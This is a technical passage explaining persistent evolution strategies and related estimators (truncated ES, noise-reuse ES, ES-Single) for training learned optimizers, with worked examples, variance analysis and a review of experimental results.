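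The ablation, which used small_fc, shows how much ELO depends on the expert. With the buffer alone, outer training became unstable, the meta-gradients grew much larger and noisier, and the resulting optimizer did badly on GPT-2. With the expert alone, training was stable and the results were much better than without the expert. Adding the buffer improved the results again, by a margin that widened in the later part of the GPT-2 run. Since both versions used the same expert, this widening is the best evidence that practice on late states helps late training.

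## Persistent evolution strategies

Much recent work on learned optimizers, including ELO, uses persistent evolution strategies (PES) to estimate the outer gradient. Vicol and colleagues designed PES so that an outer loop could update the meta-parameters after every short segment of a run while still following the gradient for the whole run.

### A gradient from pairs of runs

Evolution strategies (ES) often tests perturbations in pairs. The outer loop draws a random perturbation $\epsilon$ from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate, trains once with $\eta+\epsilon$ and once with $\eta-\epsilon$, and compares the results:

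$$g = \frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2}\left[F(\eta+\epsilon)-F(\eta-\epsilon)\right].$$

If the first run ends with the higher loss, the estimate points along $\epsilon$, and the outer loop moves $\eta$ the other way. One pair measures the slope in only one random direction, so the outer loop averages over many pairs.

Pairing removes much of the noise. Suppose the loss is 5 and rises by 2 for each unit of $\eta$, with $\sigma=0.1$. Without pairing, a perturbation of 0.1 gives an estimate of 52 and a perturbation of −0.1 gives −48. Their average, 2, is correct, but each estimate alone is far off. The paired formula gives 2 from a single pair because the loss of 5 cancels.

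### Why ES on short segments is still biased

ES on complete runs allows one outer update per run. Truncated ES, which Metz and colleagues used, makes an outer update after every $K$ inner updates. All the perturbed learners start from the same saved state and train for $K$ updates. The saved state then advances by $K$ updates with the unperturbed $\eta$. The outer loop then changes $\eta$ and starts the next segment from the new saved state.

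Both learners in a pair start from the same state, so comparing them does not measure how $\eta$ affected that state. Truncated ES therefore omits the same earlier effects of $\eta$ as truncated backpropagation, and using more pairs does not recover them.

The two-direction quadratic shows how much this can matter. Suppose the outer loop tunes a fixed step size over runs of 1,000 updates, split into segments of 50, and scores each segment by the loss at its end. Truncated ES then settles at a step size of about 0.33, which gives a final loss of 2.7. The best fixed step size, 1.07, gives a final loss of 1.16.

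### A separate copy for every segment

PES recovers the missing influences by treating the meta-parameters in each segment as a separate copy. Divide a run into $M$ segments and write $\eta_m$ for the copy that segment $m$ uses. All the copies have the same value, $\eta$. The loss in segment $m$ depends on its own copy and on all earlier ones, so the total is

$$L = \sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m(\eta_1,\dots,\eta_m).$$

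Changing $\eta$ changes every copy at once, so the derivative with respect to $\eta$ is the sum of the derivatives with respect to the copies. ES can estimate each of these if every copy gets its own independent perturbation $\epsilon_m$. Adding up the estimates gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\eta} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_M)\,L\right].$$

This version still needs the whole run before it can produce an estimate. But a segment's loss cannot depend on perturbations that come after it. The product of $L_m$ and a later perturbation therefore averages to zero, and the outer loop can leave it out:

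$$\frac{dL}{d\eta} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\xi_m L_m\right], \qquad \xi_m=\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_m.$$

Persistent evolution strategies (ES) can compute each term of the gradient estimate as soon as its segment ends. The method multiplies the segment's loss by the sum of all perturbations since the run began, whereas truncated ES multiplies it by only the latest perturbation.

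### The algorithm

PES trains $N$ copies of the learner in parallel, called particles. It works as follows:

1. Put all $N$ particles in the same initial state and set each particle's accumulator, $\xi^{(i)}$, to zero.
2. Draw a perturbation for every odd-numbered particle and give its negative to the next particle.
3. Train each particle for $K$ updates from its own current state, using $\eta+\epsilon^{(i)}$. Record the segment's loss $L^{(i)}$ and keep the new state.
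4. Add $\epsilon^{(i)}$ to the particle's accumulator.
5. Average $\xi^{(i)}L^{(i)}/\sigma^2$ over the particles, and move $\eta$ a small step in the opposite direction.
6. Return to step 2 for the next segment. When the inner run reaches its full length, return to step 1.

Unlike truncated ES, PES accumulates perturbations and lets each particle keep its own state from one segment to the next. Without these separate states, the effects of old perturbations would disappear before they could show up in a later loss. Each particle must store its state and an accumulator the same size as $\eta$, but memory use does not grow with $K$ or $T$.

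### A delayed cost in two segments

Consider a run of two segments and a single meta-parameter. Raising it by 1 lowers the loss in the current segment by 1. Raising it in the first segment also raises the loss in the second by 3, as cutting a step size too early might do. Measured from the starting value, the losses are

$$L_1=-\epsilon_1,\qquad L_2=3\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2.$$

If both copies rise by 1, the total loss rises by $-1+3-1=1$. The correct gradient is 1, so the outer loop should lower the meta-parameter.

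Truncated ES estimates a gradient of −1 in each segment, because both learners in a pair start the second segment from the same state. It therefore raises the meta-parameter, which increases the total loss.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose PES draws perturbations of 1 or −1, with $\sigma=1$. Reversing both signs does not change the estimate, so there are only two cases.

| $\epsilon_1,\ \epsilon_2$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $\xi_2$ | Estimate, $\xi_1L_1+\xi_2L_2$ |
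|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| 1, −1 | −1 | 4 | 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

The estimates average 1, which is the correct gradient. But half of them have the wrong sign, so PES needs many particles or small outer steps.

### What is unbiased

The PES estimate is an unbiased gradient of a smoothed objective,

$$\tilde L(\eta)=\mathbb{E}\left[L(\eta+\epsilon_1,\dots,\eta+\epsilon_M)\right],$$

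provided that $\eta$ stays fixed for the whole run. If $L$ is a quadratic function of all the copies together, smoothing raises it by the same amount everywhere, and the estimate is also unbiased for $L$ itself. In other cases, the setting that minimizes $\tilde L$ may not minimize $L$.

ES on complete runs smooths the objective differently from PES because it uses one perturbation throughout each run. When the learned parameter is a step size, ES averages over runs with slightly different constant step sizes, while PES averages over runs whose step size changes slightly from segment to segment. These changes can partly cancel over a long run, so the same $\sigma$ can smooth the two objectives by different amounts.

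In practice, PES breaks the condition that $\eta$ stays fixed, because it updates $\eta$ after every segment. With 1,000 inner updates in segments of four, the outer loop makes 250 updates per run, and the state at the start of the last segment depends on 249 earlier values of $\eta$. Vicol and colleagues call the resulting error hysteresis. Smaller outer steps reduce it but slow the outer loop. Eliminating it would require a whole run for every outer update, which is what PES is meant to avoid.

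Staggering the particles, so that they are at different stages of their runs, also helps. If they all start together, the outer loop adapts $\eta$ first to early training and then to late training. When they are staggered, each outer update averages over both.

### Noise from old perturbations

Every segment adds a perturbation to the accumulator, whether or not that perturbation affects later losses. In the simplest case that Vicol and colleagues analyze, each copy of the meta-parameters affects only its own segment, so all the older perturbations in $\xi_m$ are pure noise.

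How much harm they do depends on how the segments' gradients relate to each other. Let $P$ be the number of meta-parameters and $g$ the gradient for the whole run. With a single segment, one pair of particles gives a variance of $(P+1)\lVert g\rVert^2$. If the run has $M$ segments with identical gradients, the variance is

$$\lVert g\rVert^2\left(\frac P2+\frac{P}{2M}+1\right),$$

which falls to about half as $M$ grows, because the independent perturbations partly average out. If the segments' gradients are unrelated, the variance instead grows to roughly $\lVert g\rVert^2P(M+1)/2$. With 100 segments, this is about 50 times the variance for a single segment.

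Vicol and colleagues measured the variance on a very small recurrent network that predicts the next character in a text. As they divided the same text into more segments, the variance first fell and then grew linearly. They also derived a version of PES that backpropagates through the latest segment and uses perturbations only for the influence of earlier segments. This version cut the variance by one to two orders of magnitude but requires a differentiable loss.

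The factor $P$ is a problem for every form of ES. With 1,762 meta-parameters, as in one learned optimizer, it takes about 1,760 pairs to reduce the variance of even a single-segment estimate to $\lVert g\rVert^2$. In practice, an outer loop uses far fewer pairs and averages out the noise over many small updates. Even so, PES is better suited to learning a few step sizes or a small network than a loss or reward with millions of weights.

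### When the short-term gradient has the wrong sign

Vicol and colleagues first tested PES on an artificial problem in which a parameter $\eta$ has short-term and long-term effects of opposite sign. The state is a row of 23 numbers. At each step, every number becomes half its old value plus half its right-hand neighbor's, with $\eta$ added to the first ten numbers and subtracted from the other thirteen. The outer loop should choose $\eta$ to keep the first number at 1.

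Raising $\eta$ by 0.01 raises the first number by 0.1 after ten steps, because only the numbers that add $\eta$ have had time to influence it. In the long run, the other thirteen also influence it, and the first number ends up 0.06 lower. The experiment started at $\eta=0.5$, which sends the first number toward −3, while the correct value, $\eta=-1/6$, would bring it to the target of 1. A gradient computed over ten steps points toward a larger $\eta$, which pushes the number further from 1.

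Truncated backpropagation through one or ten steps diverged, while PES with 1,000 particles did nearly as well as the exact gradient. Vicol and colleagues ran this experiment to check for bias rather than to compare how much compute the methods use, and 1,000 particles is a lot for a problem with one parameter.

### Tuning learning rates and training optimizers

The more realistic experiments compared PES with truncated ES. Both methods smooth the objective and use only scores, so differences in their results are easier to attribute to truncation than those in Jackson and colleagues' comparison of ES with meta-gradients.

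One experiment used Wu and colleagues' decay formula for the step size of a small MNIST classifier. Each run had 5,000 updates, and the outer loop minimized the sum of the training losses. With segments of 10 or 100 updates, truncated ES converged to a poor combination of initial step size and decay, while PES found the best region. PES also succeeded when the objective was validation accuracy, which has no useful derivative.

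In another experiment, the outer loop tuned 29 settings of a Fashion-MNIST classifier: 12 step sizes, 12 momentum values and the widths of five layers. Each run lasted 1,000 updates, split into segments of 10. With only ten particles, PES reached a lower summed validation loss than truncated ES or random search, and used less computation.

Vicol and colleagues also trained a learned optimizer on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, splitting each run of 1,000 updates into segments of four. PES reached a lower average training loss than truncated ES, and its results varied less across random starting weights of the optimizer.

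A smaller experiment tuned a parameter of the loss instead of the optimizer, the weight on a penalty for large coefficients in a linear regression. With one-step segments and four particles, truncated ES was again biased, while PES reached the right value from every starting point. A single penalty weight is far simpler than a learned loss network, but the result shows that truncation can bias the tuning of the loss as well as the step size.

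### Final loss or summed loss

Most of these experiments minimize the loss summed or averaged over the run. This makes sense if fast learning matters in itself, but it still favors early progress. In a run of $T$ updates, if the loss drops by 1 at update $t$ and stays down, the sum falls by $T-t+1$. With 1,000 updates, a drop at update 10 lowers the sum by 991, while the same drop at update 990 lowers it by only 11.

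The ranking of schedules can change completely as a result. The table gives results for three schedules on the two-direction quadratic.

| Schedule for 1,000 updates | Average loss | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy throughout | 4.9 | 4.78 |
| Step size 1, then 10 greedy updates | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| Step size 1.9, then 20 greedy updates | 10.6 | 0.14 |

The schedule with the lowest final loss has the highest average loss of the three, higher even than the greedy schedule's. Minimizing average loss in the outer loop would therefore rule out this schedule, even though the objective covers the full horizon and its gradient estimate is unbiased.

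PES can target the final loss instead if it scores each segment by how much the loss changed. Let $J_m$ be the loss at the end of segment $m$. The changes form a telescoping sum, in which the intermediate losses cancel and only $J_M-J_0$ remains. Greedy segments start from the same sum, but PES also accounts for each segment's effect on later ones. Regrouping the terms of its estimate gives

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\xi_m(J_m-J_{m-1}) = \xi_MJ_M-\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\epsilon_{m+1}J_m.$$

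In the second sum on the right, each $J_m$ precedes the perturbation that multiplies it, so these products average to zero. The first term is the ES estimate for the final loss. The outer loop can therefore target the final loss while updating after every segment, although the extra products add noise.

Measuring the changes in loss also adds noise. Evaluating the whole training set after every segment would take too much computation, so Vicol and colleagues used one random mini-batch for all the loss measurements in a run. If they had switched mini-batches between segments, the measured changes would have reflected differences in the data as well as changes in the learner.

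*Celo* minimizes the mean training loss over the run. *GradMetaNet* (2025), which introduces a network design for processing gradients, uses PES to train learned optimizers to minimize the final loss, after 2,000 updates on image tasks and 5,000 on a language model.

### Reusing one perturbation

Two groups independently found a simpler way to reduce the noise. *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (Li, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) introduces noise-reuse evolution strategies, and *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (Vicol, Kolter and Swersky, 2023) introduces ES-Single. In both methods, a particle keeps the same perturbation for its whole run. After each segment, the outer loop multiplies the loss by that perturbation, so it needs no accumulator. Particles still keep their states between segments,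 so both methods can detect delayed effects.

In the two-segment example, setting $\epsilon_1=\epsilon_2=\epsilon$ gives losses of $-\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$. If the perturbations are 1 or −1, the estimate is then always $-1+2=1$, whereas the PES estimate is either 3 or −1. If they are normally distributed, using the same perturbation in both segments leaves some noise but reduces the variance of the second segment's estimate from 24 to 8.

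Li and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about a family of methods that draw new perturbations at different intervals. It assumes that the difference between the two losses in a pair depends linearly on the perturbations. PES then has an extra variance, for each loss it measures, of

$$\frac P2\sum_{j,k}\lVert g_j-g_k\rVert^2,$$

where $g_j$ is the effect of segment $j$'s copy of the meta-parameters on that loss. PES in effect measures these contributions separately and then adds them, although the outer loop needs only their sum. The extra term is large when early and late contributions differ. PES is therefore especially noisy when a setting's immediate and delayed effects conflict, which is when correcting for truncation matters most.

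Li and colleagues prove that reuse gives the lowest variance in the family, while Vicol, Kolter and Swersky measured slightly lower variance for PES when a run had 10 to 100 segments. The results differ because the proof concerns an estimate from one randomly chosen segment, whereas the ES-Single measurement adds up the estimates from a complete run. Over a complete run, PES can benefit from averaging over several independent perturbations.

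### How much the lower variance helps

Li and colleagues trained a learned optimizer with 1,762 parameters on runs of 1,000 updates. Noise reuse reached a low loss early in outer training. PES took five times as long to reach the same loss, ES on complete runs took nine times as long, and truncated ES did not reach it during the experiment.

They also used the methods to train simple policies for two simulated bodies, Swimmer and Half Cheetah, over episodes of 1,000 steps. Truncated ES failed on both. PES solved Swimmer, but more slowly than noise reuse, and did not solve Half Cheetah. ES on complete episodes needed 10 times as many sequential steps as noise reuse on Swimmer and 60 times as many on Half Cheetah. These ratios hold only if there are enough processors to run all the particles at once, so the advantage of noise reuse would be smaller with fewer processors.

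Noise reuse can also have lower variance than ES on complete runs for the same total computation, because it can divide that computation among many short segments with different perturbations. Li and colleagues prove this under the assumption, roughly, that the gradients from different segments point in similar directions. They expect this to be common because a change that lowers the loss in one part of a run usually lowers it elsewhere. But in the step-size experiment with Adam, the early and late parts of the run favored opposite changes, so the assumption is least certain to hold where short-horizon bias is strongest.

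ES-Single gave similar improvements over PES. On the artificial problem with 23 numbers, it worked with as few as four particles, while PES became unstable with fewer than 1,000. On the MNIST schedule, both methods found the right region, but PES sometimes drifted out of it. The difference was larger for a learned optimizer trained on runs of 5,000 updates in segments of 10. With 500 segments per run, PES did badly because of its variance, truncated ES did badly because of its bias, and ES-Single did much better than either.

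ES-Single also suits the telescoping sum because it uses one perturbation for the whole run. The segment estimates then add up to exactly $\epsilon(J_M-J_0)$, without the extra products that make PES noisy. When Vicol, Kolter and Swersky tuned a schedule on Fashion-MNIST with the final training loss as the objective, ES-Single took a smoother path than PES and reached the best value sooner.

Even so, recent work on learned optimizers has often stayed with PES. *Celo*, *Celo2*, *GradMetaNet* and Huang and colleagues all use it. They may lose little by doing so. *Celo* uses segments of 50 updates and runs of at most 2,000 updates, or 40 segments, and *GradMetaNet* has 40 to 100 segments in its main tasks. In this range, PES was about as precise as ES-Single in the measurements on complete runs. Reusing perturbations should matter more if runs become much longer while segments stay short.

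### The length of the run

None of these estimators corrects for an inner run that is too short. Whoever designs the outer loop still decides where the run ends. The runs in *Celo* stop at 2,000 updates or earlier, so even perfect gradients contain no information about update 50,000.

On the two-direction quadratic, suppose the inner runs last 50 updates and PES divides them into segments of 10. If PES targets the final loss and uses small perturbations, it should settle near a step size of 0.55. That step size is right for 50 updates but only about half the best value for 1,000.
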